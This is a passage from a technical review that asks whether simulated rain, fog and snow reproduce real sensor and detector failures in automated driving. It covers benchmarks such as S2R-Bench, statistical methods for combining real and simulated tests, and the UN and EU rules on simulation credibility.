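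### Equivalent rainfall along a test path

Xia and colleagues propose replacing the nominal rate with an estimate of the real rain that a particular path through the facility most resembles. They calculate this estimate in three steps.

First, they score how natural the drops are at each point on the path. They count the drops in a grid of 32 size classes by 32 speed classes. They then compare this grid with the average grid from real rain of about the same intensity, and subtract a penalty for combinations of size and speed that the real rain did not contain. A score of 1 would mean a perfect match.

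Second, they average the rainfall along the path, giving more weight to points with natural drops. If Rᵢ is the rainfall at point i and wᵢ is its score, the equivalent rainfall is

R_eq = Σ wᵢRᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

Weighting rainfall rates of 6, 10 and 14 millimetres an hour by their scores of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 gives an equivalent rainfall of 8.7 millimetres an hour, compared with a plain average of 10.

Third, they attach an uncertainty band. It starts from the variation in rainfall along the path and widens if the drops are unnatural. It widens again if lidar measurements of a dummy 20 metres away (the number of points on it and their average reflectivity) fall outside the range recorded in real rain.

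The team applied the method to five measured paths and a sixth, path VI, which they estimated from the paths on either side of it:

| Path | Average rainfall (mm/h) | Equivalent rainfall (mm/h) | Score for natural drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 11.0 | 8.4 ± 0.95 | 0.49 |
| II | 15.8 | 13.2 ± 1.75 | 0.23 |
| III | 15.2 | 13.0 ± 1.55 | 0.25 |
| IV | 11.3 | 11.5 ± 0.31 | 0.43 |
| V | 6.4 | 5.5 ± 0.87 | 0.69 |
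| VI | 8.9 | 8.3 ± 0.34 | 0.46 |

They recommend paths IV and VI, which had fairly even rain and lidar readings close to those in real rain. Checking only the drops would have favored path V, which had by far the most natural ones, but the lidar there returned many more points from the dummy than it does in real rain of that intensity.

The method is clearly better than reporting the nominal rate, but the narrow bands are easy to misread. The ±0.31 for path IV describes how consistent the rain is along the path, with adjustments whose size the researchers chose. It does not mean that a sensor would respond as it does in real rain of 11.2 to 11.8 millimetres an hour, and the score of 0.43 suggests that the drops were still quite unnatural. The mapped area was only 7.2 metres long, so most of the 20 metres between the lidar and the dummy lay outside it. As the researchers acknowledge, the lidar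 readings cannot independently confirm the choice of path, because they helped to determine it.

The instrument used to measure artificial rain is another source of doubt. Xia and colleagues measured the local rainfall with a disdrometer, which sizes and times drops as they cross a beam of light. *Rain Validation* describes the rainfall rates from ROADVIEW's disdrometer as unsuitable for artificial rain, so that team also collected the water for 30 minutes and weighed it. Montalban and colleagues warn that their disdrometer could not detect drops smaller than 0.2 millimetres, which may be why it registered so few at the foggy 20-millimetre setting. A European technical report, *Calibration and accuracy of non-catching precipitation measurement instruments*, lists making realistic drops in a laboratory among the obstacles to calibrating such devices. Engineers therefore need realistic artificial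 rain to check the same instruments they use to check artificial rain.

The method cannot produce a score for rain above 20 millimetres an hour because Xia and colleagues have no heavier real rain for comparison. ROADVIEW's reference was even smaller, with 370 rainy minutes recorded over five days. Engineers can check a computer model against physical measurements from a rain facility, but the facility's rain is itself simulated and also needs to be compared with real rain. ROADVIEW used data recorded at CARISSMA and PAVIN to model how bad weather adds noise to sensor signals, so any fault in the artificial rain could carry over into the models.

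Artificial rain can still rigorously test how well a model predicts a sensor's signal from the drops in the air. If engineers measure those drops and enter them into the model, its prediction should match the sensor's signal even when the drops are unlike those in natural rain. The dataset behind *REHEARSE-3D* (2025), recorded in CARISSMA's artificial rain, supports such tests because it includes drop sizes, wind and visibility along with the sensor data. A good match would show that the model handles light and water correctly, but engineers would still need measurements in heavy natural rain to know which drops a real cloudburst contains.

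### What each comparison misses

Even with a good reference, the result depends on what engineers compare:

| What they compare | Typical measure | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Matched signals | Error in distance or brightness | Whether the error affects the detector |
| Collections of signals | Fréchet inception distance | Errors in individual scenes |
| Overall detector scores | Average precision | Whether the detector misses the same objects |
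| Individual objects | Agreement on each object | Why the detector missed an object |
| Failure patterns | Change in detection as conditions worsen | Conditions without real measurements |
| Evidence used by the detector | Influence of each part of the image | Whether the car would be safe |

Matching individual signals is the most direct test of fidelity, but an average over a whole image can hide a serious error in a small object, as with the horse in the lidar scan.

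A detector can score the same on real and simulated images while missing different objects in each. Suppose it finds 80 of 100 pedestrians in real images and 80 of the same 100 in simulated ones. The 20 it misses in simulation could all be people it finds in the real images, in which case the simulator would reproduce none of the real misses.

In *Instance Performance Difference*, Chen and Negrut (2024) avoid this by pairing each real object with its synthetic copy and comparing how well an algorithm detects the two. They used the method to choose between ways of generating images of rocks on lunar terrain. The pairing is practical there because rocks don't move, but a crowded street in a snowstorm would be much harder to copy object by object.

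Failure patterns are closer to what a safety test needs. *Identification of Fine-grained Systematic Errors via Controlled Scene Generation* (2024) tested whether hiding part of a car affects a vision model in the same way in real and synthetic images. To control how much of the car was hidden, the researchers cut cars out of real photographs and placed one in front of another, so even their real images were partly artificial. The rank correlation between the two sets of results was 0.91, where 1 means that both put the conditions in the same order of difficulty. This is strong agreement about which conditions are harder, but it does not show that the model fails at the same level of difficulty in both. A detector could miss a real car that is half hidden but miss a simulated one only when it is 80 per cent hidden, and the order would still match.

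Two recent papers go further and examine whether a network reaches its answer in the same way in real and simulated scenes. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (2026) describes how a steering network could output the same angle for a real scene and its synthetic copy, but rely on lane boundaries in the real scene and a rendering flaw in the sky in the synthetic one. *C-DFF* (2026) compared real drives from KITTI with virtual copies and found that some networks relied on different parts of the scene in the two versions.

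This matters more for edge cases than for ordinary driving. In clear weather, the steering network would pass every comparison of outputs. In fog that hid the lane boundaries but left the flaw in the sky visible, it could steer well in simulation but fail on the road. Engineers can check for this weakness before anyone has recorded the fog, because they can do it in clear weather, where they have plenty of real scenes to copy. But a network that relies on the lane boundaries in both the real and simulated scenes could still fail at one fog density in simulation and another on the road, and engineers would need measurements in real fog to find that difference.

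## How simulated perception failures compare with real ones

One way to check simulated bad weather is to run the same detector on real and simulated versions of a condition and compare its scores. In a 2025 benchmark, simulated fog appeared to lower a camera detector's scores less than real fog did, and a lidar detector's scores more. If both findings held, a developer who relied on the simulation could trust the camera too much in fog and the lidar too little. The camera finding probably holds, but the lidar finding may be due to which streets the researchers happened to record.

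### One detector in real and simulated weather

For *S2R-Bench*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) drove a car about 700 kilometres in Beijing between December 2023 and January 2024. The car carried a camera, an 80-beam lidar and two 4D radars, which measure height as well as distance, direction and speed. The dataset has 151 sequences of about 20 seconds each, with 10,117 labelled frames in total, recorded by day and night on city streets, motorways and village roads. The disturbed recordings include 2,206 frames in light snow, 1,198 in moderate snow, 1,604 in fog and 600 in strong light. Others come from tunnels, from bumpy roads that put the camera and lidar out of alignment, and from snowy days when mist or dust blurred the images.

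To simulate the same conditions, the researchers applied four corruption suites to clean recordings. These were the suite by Dong and colleagues, MultiCorrupt, Robo3D and RoboDepth, which alters only images. They then trained detectors on clean data and tested them on the real and simulated disturbances. These are the average precision (AP) scores for cars, leaving out simulated scores that probably belong to unaltered data:

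| Condition | Camera, real | Camera, simulated | Lidar, real | Lidar, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light snow | 25.2 | 21.8 to 31.4 | 54.1 | 15.1 to 25.6 |
| Moderate snow | 9.1 | 15.4 to 22.4 | 58.2 | 18.6 to 22.7 |
| Fog | 7.9 | 22.7 to 30.6 | 37.6 | 24.4 |
| Strong light | 22.4 | 15.5 to 31.5 | 31.1 | 24.6 |

In fog, the camera detector scored three to four times as high on simulated data as on real data. Its scores on real data in fog and moderate snow were so low that it was nearly useless. The score in moderate snow, 9.09, is one-eleventh of 100, which suggests that the researchers calculated AP at eleven levels of recall and that the detector reached only the lowest. If so, it found fewer than 10 per cent of the cars.

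Wang and colleagues simulated fog with an effect from the same image-editing library that Dong and colleagues used. The simulated fog may have been too mild because the effect lays a grey layer of equal strength over near and distant cars, while real fog hides the distant ones.

The lidar scored exactly 24.42 in simulated fog in all three suites that alter lidar data, because Wang and colleagues used Robo3D's fog method each time. The three scores therefore come from a single simulation and don't independently confirm one another.

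### Different streets and unaltered data

Wang and colleagues made the simulated fog sets from what appear to be only eight clean sequences, while the real fog came from other drives on different streets. A difference in score could therefore come from the fog or from the cars in the scenes, which may have been closer or less hidden in one set than in the other.

The camera detector probably scored 38.78 on the clean scenes. It got exactly that score on Robo3D's version of every condition, and Robo3D alters only lidar data, so the images were almost certainly the clean ones. It also scored 38.78 in every simulation of misalignment, which moves only the lidar's points. By the same reasoning, the lidar detector's clean score was probably 33.20, which recurs in simulated snow, strong light and tunnels.

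If so, the lidar detector did better in real fog (37.63) than on clean data without fog (33.20). Fog does not improve a lidar, so the cars on the foggy streets must have been easier to detect. A fairer comparison uses the share of the score that each kind of fog removed. Simulated fog lowered the lidar score from 33.20 to 24.42, a loss of 26 per cent. Real fog would have removed the same share if the detector's clear-weather score on the foggy streets had been about 51:

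37.63 / (1 − 0.26) ≈ 51.

If that score was above 51, real fog hurt detection more than simulated fog did, and the simulation was too mild for the lidar as well. A score above 51 is quite plausible, because the same detector scored 54 and 58 in real snow and 67 in real tunnels.

The camera result is more reliable. Simulated fog removed between 21 and 41 per cent of the camera detector's score. Real fog would have done no more harm than that only if the detector's clear-weather score on the foggy streets were as low as 10 to 14. The detector scored 25 in real light snow, although on other streets.

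The radar scores are a reason for caution, though. One radar scored 9.0 in real fog and 28.6 in simulated fog, yet fog in the air barely weakens a radar signal. Water on the radar's cover may have lowered the real score, as it seems to have done at the British test site, or the cars on those streets may have been hard for a radar to detect. One simulation of strong light also reduced this radar's score from probably 28.9 on unaltered data to 1.5, which has no physical basis because sunlight does not dazzle a radar.

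Labels can also make simulated and real failures look more different than they are. To simulate misalignment, the researchers moved and turned the points from each sensor. The lidar detector's score fell to between 3.7 and 6.8, and both radars scored zero. On the real misaligned recordings, the lidar detector scored 40.2. People had labelled the real cars by drawing boxes around the lidar points, so when the lidar shifted, the boxes did too. In the simulation, the points moved but the labels apparently didn't, so a detector that put a car exactly where the lidar points were would have been marked wrong.

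Some of the published numbers look like copying errors. The lidar detector's scores in real fog, 37.63 in three dimensions and 50.41 seen from above, appear again for a detector that combines lidar with the camera. In another experiment, with detectors trained on simulated data, Wang and colleagues report identical scores in real fog and in Robo3D's fog for the lidar and both radars, which they present as a close match. But the same six numbers appear in the first experiment, where the detectors were trained differently, so a mistake in the table is more likely than a perfect simulation.

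Wang and colleagues call a simulation good if the detector's score on it is within 30 per cent of its score on real data. A simulation that leaves the data unchanged can meet this standard. For the detector that combines lidar and camera, they identify Robo3D's strong-light simulation as the closest match, with a score 6.5 per cent above the real one. But the detector gets the same score, 34.09, on Robo3D's tunnel and misalignment simulations, so the data were probably unaltered in all three.

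The size of the gap also depended on the detector's training. When the researchers trained the camera detector on real disturbed recordings, it scored 21.5 in real fog and 18.9 to 20.0 in simulated fog. The simulation, which had been far too mild for the first version, was now slightly too harsh. Part of the change may have come from training on streets like those in the real test, but developers should still repeat the comparison after retraining a detector.

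### Ranking networks by simulated weather

A simulated corruption that is harder or easier than real bad weather could still show which of two networks handles that weather better. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* with segmentation networks, which label every pixel of an image as road, car, person and so on. They took networks trained on Cityscapes and tested them on Cityscapes images with 15 artificial corruptions, at the middle of five severity levels, and on ACDC, a set of real street images in fog, rain, snow and darkness.

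They then calculated the correlation between the networks' scores on the two sets. A correlation of 1 means that the scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated in this respect:

| Artificial corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Average of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.759 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

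Based on squared correlations, scores in artificial snow account for about 75 per cent of the variation in scores in real snow, but scores in artificial fog account for only 12 per cent of the variation in scores in real fog. The frost corruption, which overlays a partly transparent picture of ice on the image, predicted performance in real fog better than the fog corruption did, so a corruption's name is evidently a poor guide to the real condition it represents.

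The night result is weak evidence about careful simulations of darkness, because the brightness corruption lightens images. The 15 corruptions do not include rain.

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the average that artificial corruptions are a reliable proxy for real conditions when comparing networks, and that researchers do not need to collect real images of those conditions. The second claim goes too far. Newer, better networks tend to score higher on everything, which raises the correlation even if the corruption does not resemble real weather. A high correlation also supports only the ranking of the networks, not their absolute scores.

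The results for artificial snow, which looks reliable in this study and unreliable in *S2R-Bench*, therefore don't contradict each other. A developer could use artificial snow to choose between networks and still be badly misled about whether the chosen one can drive in moderate snow.

The comparison is also confounded because the artificial and real weather were again in different images. ACDC includes clear-weather pictures of roughly the same places as its bad-weather ones, and adding the corruptions to those pictures would have removed much of the problem.

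### From the sensor to the steering

A lower detection score does not always change how a car drives. In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) studied when it does by driving a small-scale car around indoor tracks with obstacles and comparing it with a digital copy. The car had a camera and a depth sensor with a range of 5 metres, which served as its lidar.

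They tested two driving systems. In the camera system, a single network turned images into driving commands. It had learned from nearly 180,000 images, based on 50 laps of one room. The lidar system grouped the measured points into obstacles, and a planner steered around them.

Each system drove in up to four ways. In software-in-the-loop tests, everything was simulated. In vehicle-in-the-loop tests, the real car moved around the room, but the driving system received only simulated sensor data. In mixed reality, it received the car's real sensor data with virtual objects added. The fourth test was ordinary driving with real obstacles. These are the numbers of runs that ended with the car leaving the lane or hitting an obstacle:

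| Driving system and course | Real | Software only | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, hard | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |
| Lidar, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Lidar, hard | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Lidar, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 0 of 3 |

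Every kind of test gave the correct result on the easy course, so a team that ran only that course would have missed the simulator's errors. On the hard course, which had one obstacle on a bend and another just after it, the simulator produced false alarms for the camera system and false confidence for the lidar system. In the unfamiliar room, it produced false confidence for the camera system as well, probably because the simulated images did not reproduce the room's distracting background. The simulator was therefore too harsh in some cases and too easy in others, depending on the driving system and the room.

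The experiment also separates errors in perception from errors in the car's movement. Given the same throttle commands, the simulated car travelled 30 per cent further than the real one, and its left turns had a 45 per cent smaller radius. Vehicle-in-the-loop testing removed nearly all of these errors because the real car was moving. The camera system still failed all five runs on the hard course, although it completed every run there in reality. It stopped failing only when it received real images with virtual objects added.

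For the lidar system, the researchers bypassed perception and gave the planner the true obstacle positions. The real car then completed all eight runs on the hard course, where it had previously failed half its runs. The typical distance between its path and the simulated one, by a measure that compares whole routes, fell from 1.37 metres to 0.25. Lambertenghi and colleagues conclude that differences in perception mattered more than differences in actuation (how the car responds to commands).

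That conclusion is well supported for this car, but it might not apply to emergency braking on a wet road. In the throttle tests the car averaged only 0.6 metres per second, which requires very little tyre grip. The researchers also acknowledge that their tracks were simple and their simulator was not fully photorealistic, so the perception gap may have been larger than in an industrial simulator.

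The numbers of runs are small too. The lidar system failed in four of eight runs both in mixed reality and in reality, but that result is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 16 to 84 per cent. The collision locations are better evidence, and in mixed reality the car hit obstacles in the same place as in reality. In vehicle-in-the-loop testing it hit a different obstacle, so the two failures in those eight runs should not be counted as partial agreement with the real tests.

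Mixed reality is attractive for testing degraded sensors because real fog or a real dirty lens can supply the disturbance, but the virtual objects have to be degraded too. In this experiment, the software pasted virtual objects over the camera image and, for each depth measurement, kept whichever surface was closer, real or virtual. If engineers used this method in real fog to add a virtual car 50 metres away, the car would appear clearly in the simulated sensor data even if the fog would have hidden a real car at that distance, and the test would give them false confidence. The software would first have to weaken the virtual car's signal to match the fog in front of it, so engineers would still need an accurate fog model.

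### Replaying both passes and failures

Full-size cars are harder to test in this way. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, described scenarios and safety requirements in a formal language, used algorithms to generate test cases in simulation, and selected some to run on a track. In scenarios with a pedestrian, 62.5 per cent of the cases that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe on the track, and 93.3 per cent of those that were safe in simulation were also safe on the track.

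More than a third of the simulated failures were false alarms, while about one in 15 simulated passes was false confidence. The false-confidence rate is more valuable because few replays measure it. The FADE trials on a real car, for example, covered only failures.

Most simulated tests end in a pass, so a simulator can miss many real failures even if 93.3 per cent of the cases it passes also pass on the track. Suppose a simulator runs 1,000 cases and 100 fail. At the rates that Fremont and colleagues found, about 62 of those failures would be real. About 60 of the 900 passes would fail on the track, so the simulator would have missed nearly half of the real failures.

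These rates are only illustrative, because the researchers chose which cases to replay and a random sample might give different results. The sample also seems to have been small, since the smallest counts that give these percentages are 5 of 8 and 14 of 15. If one of 15 replayed cases that had passed in simulation failed on the track, we could be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate for such cases is below about 28 per cent.

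These rates also describe the behaviour of the whole car. A pedestrian test can fail on the track because the lidar detected the pedestrian late or because the car braked less sharply than it did in simulation. To apply the result to perception, engineers would have to record when the real and simulated sensors first detected the pedestrian in each pair of runs.

### The wider research and the view from industry

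The 2026 mapping of 235 studies by Lambertenghi and colleagues shows that comparisons of simulated and real perception failures are unusual. Perception is the most studied part of the gap between simulation and reality. 84 studies address only perception, and another 21 address it alongside other aims. Of these 105 studies, 56 deal with cameras, 23 with lidar, 10 with radar and 16 with several sensors together.

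Of the 235 studies, 107 compare sensor signals or perception scores, while 34 report safety outcomes such as collisions. Few studies measure more than one kind of outcome, and only nine measure three or more.

Direct or matched comparisons between simulation and reality are fairly common (132 studies), but the match may cover only part of the test. One lidar study in the mapping used the same scenario and road-user movements for the real and simulated sensors, a control that *S2R-Bench* lacks. The radar comparisons by NVIDIA and by Longman and colleagues also used matched layouts, but with stationary targets and no bad weather.

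The mapping cannot show which methods work best because it counts publications, several of which may reuse the same method or dataset. Lambertenghi and colleagues also could not determine how many studies had traced an error from the sensor through the car's behaviour to a changed test result. They add that improving on an older simulator does not make the remaining error acceptable. Of the 179 studies that tried to reduce the gap, 15 did not properly evaluate whether they had succeeded.

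The mapping covers only peer-reviewed work published in English since 2018, so it leaves out many industrial reports. Car companies may have made better comparisons and kept them private. Four-fifths of the studies released no code, data or other material, which makes it hard for others to notice problems such as repeated scores.

For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine practitioners at nine companies, mostly large vehicle manufacturers, in six countries. The practitioners judged a simulator by its purpose. One that is good enough for testing planning or control may be unsuitable for testing perception, where the result can depend on materials, reflections and other scene details.

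They considered perception particularly difficult to test because many features of the environment affect it and its errors spread to planning and control. Two of them described lighting, shadows and sensor behaviour as costly or difficult to reproduce. Some saw promise in reconstructing scenes with Gaussian splatting, but said it still handles physical materials, reflections and objects that change shape poorly. Another pointed out that even judging the realism of generated images and point clouds is difficult.

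One engineer noted that simulated and real failures can differ even when the sensor model is accurate. Developers often shrink or convert a neural network so that it runs fast enough on the car's computer, and the converted network can behave differently from the original. A simulation that runs the original network could therefore reproduce fog perfectly and still predict the wrong detection. Engineers can avoid this by testing the converted network, preferably on the car's own hardware.

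Another described serious failures that occur only occasionally and that testers struggle to reproduce with the same set-up. This is one more reason to replay a simulated failure several times before attributing it to the simulator.

Song and colleagues recruited seven of the nine participants through existing contacts and relied on what participants said without inspecting any test results. The interviews therefore help explain why perception is hard to simulate, but they cannot show how often a system that passes in simulation fails in the real world. One participant noted that companies rarely publish comparable results, so outsiders cannot work out that rate either.

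### Too easy, too harsh or untested

The evidence is uneven across sensors and conditions. This table combines the studies in this section with earlier results for KITTI-C, the LISA rain model and FADE. "Untested" means that none of them makes a usable comparison of real and simulated failures:

| Condition | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | Probably too easy | Probably too harsh for pedestrians in KITTI-C, otherwise unclear | Unclear |
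| Snow | Probably too easy in moderate snow, mixed in light snow | Unclear | Unclear |
| Rain | Untested | Too harsh in LISA | Untested |
| Strong light | Mixed | Unclear | Too harsh in one suite |
| Night | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Dirty or covered sensor | Often too harsh in FADE | Untested | Untested |
| Misaligned sensor | Untested | Sometimes too harsh in FADE | Untested |

The camera entries for fog and snow are the most worrying because they could create false confidence. But they come from simple image corruptions, and a physical model that uses the distance to each object might do better. None of these studies tested such a model against real fog on the same streets.

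The FADE trials could reveal only faults that were too harsh, because they included no simulated passes.

Each row also describes a single disturbance. None of these studies compared real and simulated failures when several disturbances occurred together, such as a wet lidar cover, low sun and patchy fog.

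## What imperfect simulation can support in a safety claim

A simulator that makes fog too easy for a camera can still be useful, depending on what a developer concludes from it. Showing that a fault exists requires a much less accurate simulator than showing that a car is safe enough to drive without a human.

### Four uses and the accuracy they need

These are the main uses of simulation, from the least to the most demanding:

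| Use | What the simulator has to get right | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Finding failures | A fair share of the failures it reports | Replays of some simulated failures |
| Comparing software versions | The order of the versions | Real scores for several versions in the same condition |
| Passing or failing a test | The result of each test | Replays of passes and failures, especially close to the pass mark |
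| Estimating risk on the road | The failure rate in each condition | Randomly chosen replays, and data on how often each condition occurs |

Finding failures is the use of simulation that tolerates the most error, because a false alarm wastes only engineering time. However, a list of simulated failures contains no information about real failures that the simulator missed.

Comparing two versions of a perception system in simulation works if the simulator's errors affect both alike, but they may not. If the new version relies more on radar and the simulator leaves out water on the radar's cover, the new version will seem to have improved more in rain than it really has.

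How accurate a simulation must be to support a pass-or-fail result depends on the safety margin. A simulation error that is harmless when the car stops well short of a pedestrian can change the result when the car barely stops in time.

The ranking is not strict. A simulator with ten false alarms and ten cases of false confidence gets 20 tests wrong but still gives the correct overall failure rate. The errors cancel only by luck, and they may no longer cancel after the next software update.

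### What a table of paired tests shows

Suppose engineers pick 200 scenarios at random from a large set of simulated fog tests and repeat each one with a real car in artificial fog. These are invented results:

| | Passes in reality | Fails in reality | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes in simulation | 150 | 6 | 156 |
| Fails in simulation | 14 | 30 | 44 |
| Total | 164 | 36 | 200 |

Of the 156 simulated passes, 6 failed in reality, a false-confidence rate of 3.8 per cent. With so few cases, the true rate could be nearly twice as high. Of the 44 simulated failures, 14 passed in reality, a false-alarm rate of 32 per cent.

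The false-confidence rate limits what further simulation can achieve. If engineers improved the software until it passed 10,000 simulated tests, and the rate stayed at 3.8 per cent, the car would still fail about 385 of them in reality. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 1 per cent, they would have to replay about 300 simulated passes in real tests without a failure, which is as many real tests as they would need without a simulator. The simulator therefore reduces the number of real tests needed for such a claim only if the results of one set of replays apply to many conditions.

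### Correcting an estimate with real tests

Paired tests can also correct an estimated average, such as a failure rate. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, do this with a statistical method called control variates. They run n tests both in reality and in simulation, and k further tests only in simulation. The estimate is

μ = (1/n) · Σ (Fᵢ − β·Gᵢ) + (1/k) · Σ β·G′ⱼ,

where Fᵢ is the real result of test i, Gᵢ is its simulated result, and G′ⱼ is the result of a further simulated test. The constant β sets how much weight the simulations get. In other words, the method takes the real average and adds β times the difference between the two simulated averages.

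In the table above, 18 per cent of the real tests and 22 per cent of the matching simulated ones failed. Suppose 25 per cent of 10,000 further simulated tests fail, which suggests that the 200 pairs were slightly easier than average. With the best value of β, which is about 0.63 here, the corrected failure rate is

0.18 + 0.63 × (0.25 − 0.22) ≈ 0.199.

The simulator reports too many failures, but this does not bias the estimate, because the same excess appears in both simulated averages and cancels out.

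The best β is the covariance of F and G divided by the variance of G, times k/(k + n). The variance of the estimate is then

Var(μ) = (Var(F)/n) · (1 − ρ²·k/(k + n)),

where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results. In the example ρ is 0.69, and the 200 pairs give the same precision as about 380 real tests alone. The simulator agrees with reality 90 per cent of the time, yet it saves less than half of the real tests.

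If simulation is practically unlimited, the number of real tests needed falls by a factor of 1 − ρ². A task that would take 1,000 real tests without a simulator then takes:

| Correlation | Real tests needed |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 190 |
| 0.7 | 510 |
| 0.5 | 750 |
| 0.1 | 990 |

Luo and colleagues at NVIDIA tested the method on 138 real drives through intersections, each paired with a simulated reconstruction. They estimated the average distance to the nearest vehicle. The real and simulated distances had a correlation of 0.995, and adding 781 simulated drives to the 138 pairs made the estimate as precise as one from 807 real drives alone. The high correlation is unsurprising because the simulator reconstructed the same drives it was compared with. The correlation does not show that simulated fog would hide the same pedestrians as real fog.

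In a second trial, with a walking robot, the correlation between simulated and real results was only 0.07, and the simulator barely helped. Training a small model to predict the real result from the simulated one raised the correlation to 0.62. But the training used 50 of the 200 pairs, so the variance fell by only about 6 per cent.

The method helps least with rare conditions, because they have the fewest real pairs. With three pairs in dense fog and a correlation of 0.9, even unlimited simulation gives only about as much precision as 16 real tests, and three pairs are far too few to measure the correlation. If the real car passes every paired test, F never varies, so β is zero and the simulations have no effect on the estimate, however many failures they contain. Pairs from light fog could make up for the missing data only if the simulator were equally accurate in dense fog, and nobody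 has measured that.

Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their method estimates averages and may miss rare, severe failures. It also assumes that the tests are a random sample of the driving in question. Developers often favour difficult scenarios, so they would have to weight the results to correct for this, as in importance sampling.

### The UN's rules

The UN adopted its first global rules for fully driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026, and they take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). The rules come in two parallel texts. UN Regulation No. 185 (R185) is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is also open to countries with other systems, such as the United States. Those countries have to write it into their own rules before it binds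 anyone.

AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* traces both texts to the UN's New Assessment/Test Method, which combines virtual, track and road tests with audits of the manufacturer and monitoring of cars in service. The manufacturer presents its evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the car poses no unreasonable risk. Session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* explain that the rules rely more on the safety case, safety management and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests.

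UN News (2026) reports that virtual tests have to meet credibility criteria. A June proposal, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools.

Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes paragraphs from R185. Under them, assessors check whether virtual, track and road tests together cover enough of the ODD, including its boundaries, and the manufacturer states which metrics and targets it used. Foretellix sells tools for measuring coverage, and its claim that "miles driven is not evidence" goes further than the paragraphs it quotes. Coverage also doesn't show that a simulation is accurate, since a manufacturer could test every density of fog with a fog model that is wrong at all of them.

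ISO 34502, a 2022 standard for scenario-based safety evaluation, sorts the causes of critical scenarios into perception disturbances, such as glare that hides a pedestrian; traffic disturbances, such as a car that cuts in; and vehicle control disturbances. Developers can use this classification as a reminder to test degraded sensors, but it cannot establish whether a simulator reproduces them accurately.

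ISO/PAS 34506, published in 2026, is the first international scheme for qualifying virtual test environments. According to Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*, the scheme covers how well the simulation performs, how its makers developed it and how testers use it. Manufacturers can use the scheme to support an application under R185, but it does not replace the regulation's requirements.

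### The EU's rules

The EU has had credibility rules for longer. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers driverless vehicles in defined areas, on fixed routes and in car parks. It counts heavy rain and low sun that dazzles cameras among the critical scenarios. It assesses a simulator by five properties:

- capability: what the simulator can do, and the associated risks
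- accuracy: how well it reproduces the target data
- correctness: how sound its data and algorithms are
- usability: what training and experience its users need
- fitness for purpose: how well it suits the ODD and the assessment

The manufacturer must identify the inputs that most affect the results, estimate the uncertainty and add safety margins to match. It must also justify how far it allows simulated results to differ from real ones. The approval authority reviews the documents and may run physical tests.

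These demands are sensible, but one is very hard to meet for degraded sensors. The validation scenarios must be sufficient for the simulator to perform "in the same manner" in scenarios outside them. Validation in lighter fog, for example, would not have revealed the sudden loss of lidar points in the French fog chamber.

In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* removed the limit of 1,500 a year per type on sales of cars with automated valet parking. It left the credibility rules unchanged.

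### The United States, the UK and China

NHTSA asked for public comments on the draft UN regulation to inform the US position and any future domestic action. It is also updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving, and will accept comments until at least 31 July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The updated guidance may include chapters on safety cases and advanced testing methods. For now, the federal approach to simulation evidence is voluntary.

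The UK helped develop the UN rules, and in October 2026 it pointed out that some of R185's requirements have no matching provision for assessing them. IGARR's *Regulatorische Neuigkeiten aus der Automobilbranche* notes that UK law restricts the label "self-driving" to authorised vehicles.

China also co-developed the global regulation, according to People's Daily Online's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). In January, China's representative described a national regulation based on the draft, with additional and more detailed provisions. China has presented a method that combines simulation, closed-site tests and road tests, but the method's 398 criteria cover whether vehicles obey traffic rules, not how accurately sensors are simulated.

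None of these bodies appears to set a numerical accuracy threshold for degraded sensing. The EU's credibility rules leave the threshold to the manufacturer's analysis, and the UN's rules seem to do the same. This may change, since a UN group is planning a second phase of work that includes credibility and testing.

A single threshold for signals would be hard to justify, because a 5-metre error in detection distance is harmless in one test but changes the result of another. A limit on the false-confidence rate in each degraded condition would be more useful. But checking a limit of 1 per cent would require about 300 replays per condition, which may be one reason regulators have not set such a limit.

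### How much of the claim simulation can carry

Some engineers think simulation can supply most of the evidence once real tests have validated it. Claytex's *AVS #6* argues that nobody can test every scenario on roads and tracks, so real tests should provide the data to check the simulator, and most testing should then be done in simulation. London, in *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, calls simulation an essential pillar of the safety case. Both Claytex and London's employer, rFpro, sell simulation software, but the argument that there are too many scenarios to test physically is still sound.

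The opposing position is that developers should use simulation to find faults and rely on track and road tests to support the claim that the car is safe. Supporters can point out that more simulation cannot reduce the false-confidence rate. They can also cite Lambertenghi and colleagues, who note that reducing one difference between simulation and reality does not by itself show that simulated and real tests will agree.

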